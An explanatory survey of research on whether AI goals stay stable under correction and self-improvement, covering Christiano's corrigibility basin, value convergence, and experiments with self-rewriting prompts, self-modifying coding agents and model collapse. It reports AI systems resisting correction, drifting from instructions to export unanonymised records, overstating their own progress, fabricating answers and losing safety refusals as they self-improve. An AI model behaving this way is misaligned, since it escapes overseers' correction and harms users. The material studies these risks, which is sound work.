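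*On the fragility of values* concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the fragile step is defining them. Suppose a system maximises U + W, where U is everything people value and W is an unrelated quantity that can vary by at most one unit. The system never gives up more than one unit of U, because the gain in W could not make up for a larger loss. In the accompanying discussion, a critic of fragility objects that the world can produce plenty of something nobody is trying to maximise, such as carbon dioxide. That is true of by-products, but the theorem's assumption about shared resources excludes them.

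### Christiano's basin around corrigibility

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who replaces it at regular intervals, based on how the robot has distributed resources so far. They find that this can benefit the person even under adversarial assumptions. But it works only if the robot accepts the new objective, and instrumental convergence implies that a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist.

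Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that distortions in goals would not build up from one system to the next if the systems were corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and help with it. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has inherited a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes the distortion on, and later systems may add more. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it is wrong about some of those preferences, it knows that the overseer would want the errors fixed, so it helps to fix them.

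Christiano argues that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so designers only have to get close enough to it. He compares a series of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes correct small missteps. Without corrigibility, they would be walking along a balance beam. He expects each round of self-improvement to shrink the gap between what the system wants and what the overseer wants.

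Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that this process will fix only the faults that engineers can detect. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak that appears on the lake, but most of the difficulty lies in working out how the ocean differs, which requires a theory of waves, salt and rust.

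After an AI system has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives, it might lose a habit of deferring to people because it has examined that habit closely. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which tests can reveal 80, and each round of testing and correction removes half of the detectable flaws that remain. After ten rounds, the system will probably pass every test, but it will still have the 20 flaws that tests cannot reveal.

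Gillen thinks training makes this worse. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, and engineers often can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. Christiano's corrigible system would want to help, but it would also be guessing about conditions it had not yet met. Gillen concedes that every problem fixed improves the odds, and that better tools for inspecting a system's internals could reveal some hidden flaws, but he still thinks the approach is almost certain to fail. He bases this on his own attempts to list flaws that testing would miss, and admits that searching for flaws could lead him to overestimate the risk.

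In the comments, one reader asked why a system could not notice a developing problem and report it before losing the motivation to do so. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but thought most such changes would be sudden, because people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse a habit. The reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with growing doubts. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy and that intervening at such a stage can sometimes work. The basin's usefulness therefore depends on how long a system keeps cooperating after its goals begin to change, which neither of them could measure.

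### When the overseer is wrong

Christiano's argument is about errors in pursuing a goal, where the system misunderstands what its overseer wants and correction reduces the misunderstanding. But the overseer may want the wrong thing, and perfect correction would then produce a system that pursues it faithfully. For example, a government could correct its AI adviser until the adviser understood its ideology perfectly, without correcting any flaws in the ideology.

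*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) treats the overseer and the AI as a single agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. This assumes that people can be mistaken about their own values. Overseers might give too much weight to a current religion or ideology, have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They might also innocently choose experiences or changes to their own minds that turn out to be harmful.

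Such a pair would reach the right values only if those values also had a broad basin of attraction. Dai does not know whether they do. He adds that if they did, the advantage of corrigibility would shrink, because a system that tried to learn human values directly could also start with some errors and still reach the right values.

One commenter suggests that the basin may be broad in some directions and narrow in others. People who are wrong about a particular moral question may correct themselves if they have good reasoning habits, because those habits expose errors, while people with bad habits might never do so. This kind of process leads to improvement only if it removes mistakes faster than it adds them.

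Another commenter doubts that the process would have only one endpoint. The AI would help to shape society, society would shape the next generation's opinions, and that generation would then correct the AI. Each step could seem reasonable to everyone alive at the time, yet the result could appal people today, such as a population that does nothing but stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Nobody would object by then, so a lack of complaints would not show that the values were right. Even a forecaster who knew that the AI was perfectly corrigible would not know what its future overseers would want from it.

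### Whether reflection has a single endpoint

A common view is that people's true values are their idealised values, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith argues that a person's reflection may not have a single endpoint, which would leave forecasters without a fixed target.

Some of the variation could come from the order in which people learn things. Friends, books and experiences change what people value, and someone who encounters them in a different order may react differently. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that the effect of this order would disappear once the person had encountered everything.

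The outcome also depends on how someone reflects. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel turns nearly all its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. Whether the altruist's idealised values are selfish may then depend on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. Requiring full information might mean that the altruist has to read it, but would still leave open how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, and which of two conflicting desires to give up.

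People also can't simply choose the method of reflection they prefer, because they may be torn between several, and asking which one they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. A process that brainwashed someone could also convince them that it was ideal. Carlsmith accepts that different methods might converge anyway. He expects some agreement even if they don't fully converge, since hardly any version of a person's idealised self would devote its life to eating bricks. So reflection might rule out many outcomes without selecting one.

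Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, have a reason to expect more convergence. People who started with different beliefs about arithmetic would converge if they reasoned well, because arithmetic has right answers. If ethics has right answers too, good reasoning should lead people towards them from many starting points.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, accepts that moral realism makes convergence more likely, but doubts that it would determine what people do. The correct moral view might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs always motivate those who hold them, people might avoid learning a truth that would require them to give up a lot. If they don't always motivate, everyone might know what is right and few might do it. Agreement about morality therefore doesn't guarantee that people will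 act alike, and a forecast of outcomes depends on how they act.

### Why present agreement may not last

People today broadly agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because these goods are useful for almost any aim. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences can both support a new hospital. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss, while the second might want to create beings with many satisfied preferences, and each might see little value in the other's plan.

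One analogy for moral reflection is walking. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whatever their directions, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The gap grows only in proportion to the distance walked, which is much slower than the growth in sensitive dependence. The analogy also assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together, and moral realists dispute this.

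Without such a pull, MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human preferences are too vague to ensure agreement. Two people who decided that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people with different starting points might use the advisers to reflect in different ways. Many might not want to reflect at all, just as politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook.

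Whether small differences in starting goals grow or shrink affects how much the difference between human and AI goals should matter to a forecaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse find both broad convergence and almost no convergence more plausible than the popular middle position, in which people would converge with each other after enough reflection but AI systems and aliens would not converge with people. If something in the world draws all reasoners to the same values, it may draw AI systems too. If nothing does, differences between people could also grow large, and a forecaster who knew that humans had stayed in control would still not know much of the outcome.

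### Trade between groups with different values

Groups that never agree might still reach an outcome that suits them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant and fairly conventional society, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

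The bargain works because the majority values each additional galaxy much less than the last, so it loses little by giving up the other galaxies. If both groups valued every additional galaxy as much as the last, and each had its own best use for them, neither would gain much from trade. They could still gain if one use served both groups. For example, a group that values bliss and one that values wisdom could create beings with both qualities.

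A small difference in goals can be harder to resolve through trade than a large one. Two groups that value worship above all else but worship different gods would compete for the same resources, and an hour of worship could serve only one god. Either group might gain more from trading with environmentalists than with each other.

Threats could destroy much of what trade achieves. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who care about animals handed over resources. On moral views that count suffering heavily, the harm could outweigh most of the good even if people carried out only a small share of such threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and that little public work exists because discussing threats could make them more common.

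They consider partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one, but they don't say that such a future is likely. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, though he had no new data.

### One system or many, and when correction stops

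Trade requires more than one party. If the X-leaning and Y-leaning optimisers each control half of a shared budget, together they buy equal amounts of X and Y in every row of the table. If one of them controls the whole budget and value is linear, it buys none of the other good. With many systems of similar power, small differences in goals matter less, and the outcome depends more on how they divide resources and what happens if they fail to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds a particular moral view.

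With a single dominant system, stopping correction one round early could change the whole outcome if value is linear, but would matter much less if value is logarithmic. Suppose an overseer gives X a weight of 49 out of 100, the AI starts at 51, and each round of correction halves the gap, so the AI's weight falls to 50 after one round and 49.5 after two. If value is logarithmic and correction stops after the first round, the AI spends just one unit too much on X. If value is linear, the AI buys only X at first, has no preference between X and Y after one round, and buys only Y, as the overseer would, after two.

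Correction could stop because a system resisted it, because tests no longer revealed any faults, or because the overseers were satisfied. The overseers could also put their own values beyond correction. Forethought gives the example of someone who uses future technology to acquire a desire to obey a particular religious teacher and a desire to keep wanting this. A perfectly corrigible AI would then continue to serve the values that person had chosen, including any mistakes in them.

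## Experiments in which AI systems modify themselves

Arguments about goal preservation and correction mostly concern systems that nobody has built, but researchers can already run small versions of recursive self-improvement. In most of these experiments, a model rewrites the text or software around it, such as its instructions, memory or tools, while its weights (the numbers that training produces) stay the same. Each round of changes takes much less computation than training a new model, so one experiment can include dozens of rounds.

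### Six models rewriting their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each run started with an empty prompt. The model wrote a draft and tested it by holding conversations with a copy of itself that had the draft as its system prompt. It could then discard the draft, adopt it as the next version, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. When it adopted a draft, it left a note for the next version and the loop began again. A fixed limit stopped most of the remaining runs at version 20.

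Each model was tested separately with three instructions: that it had no assigned goal, that it should make itself happier, and that it should create a better version of itself. The model decided what "happier" or "better" meant. Each combination was run three times, for 54 runs in all. The table shows how many runs ended because the model chose to stop.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | All runs |
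|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

Both Claude models stopped every time, usually within three versions, while GPT-4o stopped in 11% of its runs. Stroganov concludes that the starting model was a better guide to stopping than the instruction. Someone who knew only the model, and always guessed its more common outcome, would be right about 44 of the 54 runs. Someone who knew only the instruction would be right about 35, and someone who knew neither about 31. Knowing both gives 51, because some models were sensitive to the instruction: Grok-4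 always stopped unless it was trying to improve itself. (These scores are flattering, since the guesses come from the same runs that they predict.)

Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue past the limit of 20 versions, to version 101, to see whether it would stop on its own. It did not. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 and mostly changed labels and adjectives, such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", though GPT-4o described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

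The same loop settled down with some models, but others kept changing in different ways. When Grok-4 was trying to improve, it kept adding items such as "health literacy" to a list of values. GPT-5.1, trying to become happier, gave itself permission for one pleasant state after another until one prompt reached 2,813 words. In one of its happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro cycled through personas, including a Weaver, a Gardener and a Prism, criticising each before replacing it with the next.

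Some models discard drafts more readily than others, which may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o discarded only 4%. But Gemini-3 Pro discarded 44% and still rarely stopped.

### Whether runs of one model end in the same place

A process can stop in every run without having a single attractor, because different runs may stop in different places. To check whether runs stopped in the same place, Stroganov searched the final prompts for 14 families of words, each associated with a value such as honesty, safety or curiosity. The overlap between two prompts is the number of families they share divided by the number that appear in at least one prompt. For example, two prompts with six families each, four in common, have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5.

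The average overlap was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels 5,000 times, the "same model" average was about 0.49, so the 0.59 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But knowing the model helps a forecaster only a little in predicting which values the final prompt will mention.

GPT-5.1 had the highest overlap, 0.77, although it stopped in fewer than half its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's very short happiness prompts had the lowest, 0.28. In one of these runs, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words in version 1 to eight in version 6: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A model can therefore stop reliably even if its final prompts are not much alike.

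Every run also began with the same empty prompt, so the experiment does not show how wide any basin of attraction is. Measuring the width would require starting the same model from many different prompts, including some with bad values, and checking whether it moved back.

The loop seems to have brought out values that the models already had. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without a system prompt, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model. In 22 of the 54 runs, however, a new version of the prompt dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that the previous version contained. The model's values may not have changed in these cases. Sonnet's eight-word prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but the model may have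 been just as helpful when using it.

### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov also ran a blind audit of changes that five of the models made when trying to improve. He took a question that the model had used in its own tests and generated two new answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, using the old prompt, judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

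| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably tell the new answer from the old one in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, apparently because longer prompts led to wordier and less concrete replies. Opus did best, but most of its successes came from the first change, which added a prompt where there had been none. The two Claude models stopped so early that the audit had only six comparisons of later changes, of which two showed improvement, two showed decline and two showed no difference. Across all five models, the first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5.

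The models wrote 631 notes to explain or evaluate their decisions in the improvement runs. They never considered in these notes that a difference between two answers might be due to chance, and they never repeated a test to check. This matters for prediction because selection can steer a process only if the system can recognise a better version. Otherwise, harmful changes can accumulate along with harmless ones while the system reports progress.

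With three runs per condition, one different outcome would change a model's stopping rate for an instruction by 33 percentage points, so the clear contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is more reliable than the intermediate rates. The study did not check the answers against an outside benchmark, so the audit shows only what each model could detect in its own work. Stroganov measured the values written in the prompts and did not test whether the models acted on them.

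### An index of drift over repeated revisions

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift from cycle to cycle. They tested the model Qwen3-8B on 63 coding tasks, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions that test truthfulness. The model revised each answer for up to 20 cycles, using prompts based on an assessment of the previous answer. Their goal drift index is a weighted average of four measures, each between 0 and 1, that compare the current answer with the first one.

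| Measure | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Numerical representations of the two answers | 0.38 |
| Distribution | Recent answers as a group with the original ones | 0.29 |
| Structure | Length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary | How often each word appears | 0.12 |

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to match human judgements of which answers had drifted in a small set of trial tasks. But the index measures how much the answers have changed, and they can change without any change in goals. Suppose the model corrects a faulty program and the new version scores 0.2 for meaning, 0.3 for distribution, 0.5 for structure and 0.4 for vocabulary. The index is then 0.32, the same as the average for the coding tasks, although the goal was still to write a working program.

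On average, the index rose at first and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. It settled near 0.35 for coding and mathematics and between 0.38 and 0.40 for truthfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, coding quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80, but truthfulness rose only from 0.68 to 0.70. All 170 violations of the rules the model was supposed to follow occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

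Sahoo and colleagues' evidence that drift levels off is weak. The averages hide differences between tasks, since drift trended upward in 68 of the 189. Some of these may have levelled off too, because a straight line fitted to a curve that rises and then flattens also slopes upward. A bigger problem is that the procedure stopped work on a task once its index passed the threshold. This would remove the tasks with the most drift from the later averages and make drift appear to level off even if it was still growing in those tasks. Sahoo and colleagues also did not run a comparison without safeguards, and they give the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another.

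### The direction of drift in coding agents

Drift builds up faster, but is easier to predict, if it has a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in agents that wrote software but did not modify themselves.

Each agent completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, the instruction might be to pass on user records without removing names, because this made the data more useful. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the instruction, such as warnings about privacy law. Saebo and colleagues then reversed the roles, with an instruction to protect privacy and comments in favour of more useful data. They did the same for convenience against security and for efficiency against security, with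 three models and ten runs in each condition.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction when the comments appealed to privacy, but almost never when the comments argued against privacy. When the instruction put efficiency first and the comments appealed to security, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction on the first task but was breaking it in every run by the ninth. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

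Saebo and colleagues interpret this as drift towards the values a model already holds more strongly. But they also use the direction of drift to measure which value is stronger, so the explanation is partly circular. Still, the pattern fits Stroganov's finding that final prompts resembled the models' earlier descriptions of themselves. Both results suggest that instructions are easier to change than values learned in training. If so, forecasters should give more weight to how a system was trained than to the goal in its current prompt.

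### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it edit files and run commands. The agent rewrites the software, while the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. Each step works as follows:

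1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Zhang and Hu's team tested the agents on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on existing software projects. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 steps solved 50%. In a second experiment, on the multi-language benchmark Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Gains soon tapered off when the first agent made all the changes, which suggests that improved agents were better at making further improvements. Progress was also weaker without the archive of earlier agents, when each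 agent could build only on the latest version.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that lineage. Different attempts to add the same feature also led to very different scores, so the outcome of a single lineage depends on chance. The archive reduces this path dependence by letting the system return to an earlier agent and try again.

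The SWE-bench result comes from one run of about two weeks, so it can't show how much a second run would have differed. Comparing it with the Polyglot run gives a hint. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the best agent from the Polyglot run. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, about half the score of the best agent from the SWE-bench run. Although both runs started with the same agent, the choice of test made a large difference to some of the abilities that emerged.

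The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its tests or its rule for choosing parents. Several later systems relax such limits or choose parents differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators develop along with the agents. Letting the evaluators change makes the long-run outcome harder to predict, because the standard for a good agent can drift too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also note that most self-improvement loops stop making progress within a few rounds, and that even the most sophisticated still need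 people to supply the tests.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

The Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents for their coding ability. Its developers found no harmful behaviour, but warned that self-modification could worsen misalignment over many generations if the selection tests left out safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured safety separately and found that it often declined as agents improved themselves.

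In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its instructions, it refused only 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

In another experiment, software rearranged the steps in an agent's work to improve its coding score, and the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new arrangement had the agent write three answers and choose among them, which seemed harmless, but the agent could choose a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. Refusals did not count toward the coding score, and nothing else in the process protected them.

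Safety sometimes declined gradually and sometimes suddenly. When a model trained itself on coding problems it had written, its safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent remained stable for 50 rounds but became unsafe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first 50 rounds would have missed the collapse. This one unusual event seems to have caused it, although a single run can't show whether another event would have done the same later.

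These declines may not be changes in goals. In a related test with memories of past successes, none of the models behaved unsafely once the researchers removed the memories. Deleting memories could not fix the self-trained model, because the change was in its weights. Further safety training raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Fixed weights as an anchor

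In all the other experiments, the same model writes every version, and its trained values may keep pulling the process back. If each round halves a prompt's distance from those values and adds an independent error of one unit, the typical distance is 1 after the first round, 1.12 after the second, and never more than 1.16. If each system instead trains a new successor, and the trained values also move by an independent unit each round, then after 100 rounds those values will typically be 10 units from where they started, and the prompt will have moved with them.

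Sahoo and colleagues report drift that levels off after a few cycles, as one would expect in the first case. This is not evidence against the second case, because their model's weights did not change. GPT-4o's stated values persisted over 101 versions, but for the same reason, this is weak evidence about a chain in which each system trains the next.

A short experiment is also a poor test of a process meant to run for many rounds. If goals had a 5% chance of failing in each round, a ten-round experiment would find no failure about 60% of the time, but only about 0.6% of runs would last 100 rounds without one. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have passed any test that ended at round 50.

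Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. A system that can't recognise an improvement, or that optimises a score that omits safety, will not necessarily do better when its weights can change as well. More capable models might avoid such mistakes, but newer models don't always. GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o in Stroganov's audit. A better test would retrain the model in every round, repeat the whole chain many times from different starting points, and check behaviour with tests that the system did not write.

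## Experiments in which each model learns from the last

Agents that edit their own prompts or code usually keep the same trained weights. If a system instead trains a successor on its own output, the successor inherits only what it learns from that output. Researchers who study how languages change call this process iterated learning when it repeats over many generations. Each learner studies examples from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about the rule behind them, and produces new examples for the next.

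Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed such a chain in which every learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. All learners start with the same prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before they see any data. After seeing the data, each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish prove that as the chain grows longer, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

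Their example has two languages, A and B. A speaker sees an object and either says a word or stays silent. The languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives A a probability of 60%. Each learner sees one object and one response. Their formulas give these chances that a learner speaks A:

| Steps after the first speaker | First speaker uses A | First speaker uses B |
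|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |

The influence of the first speaker's language fades because it affects the data only once, while the prior affects every learner's choice. Larger lessons slow this fading but don't change the long-run odds of each language. A forecaster who knows the prior therefore knows those odds without knowing the first language. But the chain never settles on one language, so the forecaster can't say which one the hundredth learner will speak.

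### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

The endpoint changes if each learner picks the hypothesis it considers most probable. With the same two languages, the long-run share of A rises from 60% to about 95%. The share would be the same if the prior gave A 51% or 90%, so a slight bias can have as much effect as a strong one. The share depends on how much the languages overlap and how often speakers make mistakes. If the languages had nothing in common, A's share would be 50%. For more than two hypotheses, Griffiths and Kalish have only an approximate result, in which the chain centres on the hypotheses with the highest prior probability.

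With both kinds of learner, the first language eventually stops affecting later ones, unless the languages have nothing in common and speakers never make mistakes. In that case, every learner copies the previous learner perfectly, and the first language lasts forever. Finnveden and colleagues hope error correction could preserve goals in the same way.

Chains of human learners also quickly lose what the first person was shown. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers converged on an upward-sloping straight line, whatever the first participant had seen. Practical demands can change the result. In other experiments, chains produced structured languages when people had to use them to communicate, and degenerate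 ones otherwise.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also uses chains, to find out what language models assume before they see any data. The method works if the model samples from its beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) therefore develops a way to tell whether a model chooses randomly or deterministically.

Designers might be able to prevent the forgetting. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) notes that a chain with lessons of fixed length soon stops learning anything new. It shows how to change the training so that most of the probability stays on the starting hypotheses, though the chain still does not preserve the relative probabilities of those hypotheses.

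The theorem is hard to apply to recursive self-improvement because it requires every learner to have the same prior and to learn in the same way. When a laboratory changes its models' architecture or training method, it also changes what they learn easily, and therefore where the chain is heading. Someone who knew today's prior could predict only where the chain would end if the design stopped changing.

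### How repeated copying loses variety

A chain of models can also lose information simply because each model learns from a finite sample. Suppose someone takes 100 samples from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 samples from the fit, and repeats. In each round, the fitted variance is on average 1% smaller than the variance of the distribution that was sampled, because it is calculated from distances to the sample mean, which lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%.

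Average variance is higher than the variance in a typical run because a few runs keep much of theirs. A typical run has about 13% of its original variance left after 100 rounds. Correcting the 1% bias would keep the average constant, but the variance in a typical run would still fall to about 36% of its original value because random errors multiply from round to round.

The fitted mean also wanders. If the original distribution describes heights with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, then after 100 rounds the standard deviation is typically below 4 cm and the mean is about 8 cm from where it started. A forecaster can predict that nearly all the variety will eventually disappear, but not which height will remain.

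Rare cases can disappear much sooner. If 1% of the original data belong to some category, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of it. If the sample contains none, a model that fits only the categories in its sample will never produce the missing one, and neither will its successors.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of loss in generative AI models in a 2024 *Nature* paper, which made the term "model collapse" widely known. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises their finding, the tails of the original distribution disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output, and what the models learn drifts towards a degenerate approximation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up: samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best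 version the model could represent.

### Whether keeping the original data prevents collapse

In the normal-distribution example, the loss stops almost completely when the original data is kept. The table compares three rules. The first uses only the latest 100 samples in each round. The second also uses 100 samples a round, but 10 of the 100 are new samples from the original distribution. The third keeps the original data and every later sample, so the training set grows by 100 samples a round.

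| Training data | Expected variance after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% new real data each round | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Everything so far | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When all the data stay in the training set, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, so its errors have less effect. After 100 rounds, only about 1% of the data are real, yet the variance has almost stopped falling. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a recent analysis of repeated normal fits with a similar claim in its title, that collapse is avoidable "even as real data vanishes".

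*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews the dispute over whether keeping the data from every round prevents collapse in realistic models. In linear regression, keeping all the data stops the error from growing without limit, and in a variant that trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, the error levels off. Other researchers argue that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. New real data may therefore be needed in every round in the long run.

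The required share of new data also varies. A 10% share is enough in the table, but not in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image-generating models. With that share, the models' output gradually spread out instead of narrowing, so the direction of the change can also depend on the type of model.

Another remedy is to filter each model's output before training the next model on it. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes methods in which people or a second model choose which samples to keep. This can prevent collapse and steer later models towards desirable behaviour. Without filtering, repeated training can amplify biases and misalignment.

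Such checks are easier for code and mathematics than for values. A value that matters only in unusual situations is like the rare category in the sample of 100, because the training data may contain no example of it. If a model lost that value, people might not notice until such a situation arose.

### Texts passed along a chain of language models

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) had six language models play the game of telephone, in which each player passes a message to the next and it changes along the way. In each chain, the first copy of a model received a human-written text and passed its own version to the next copy, for 50 steps. The task was to rephrase the text, continue it, or write a new one inspired by it. Each model did each task five times from each of 20 starting texts, for 1,800 chains in all.

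Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicted a property's final value from its starting value. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1 and the line gives a final value of 0.4 plus 0.2 times the starting value. A text that starts at −0.5 would end at 0.3, and one that starts at 1 would end at 0.6. Repeating the process moves both towards 0.5, which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 minus the slope, or 0.8. A strength of 1 would mean that the starting value had no effect on the predicted final value.

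Toxicity had the strongest attractors. It fell quickly to almost zero, whatever the starting text. On the scale from 0 to 1, its attractors were stronger than those for positivity by 0.13 to 0.36 and those for length by 0.24 to 0.47 (95% credible intervals). Attractors were also 0.22 to 0.42 stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. Rephrasing largely preserved the original range of positivity.

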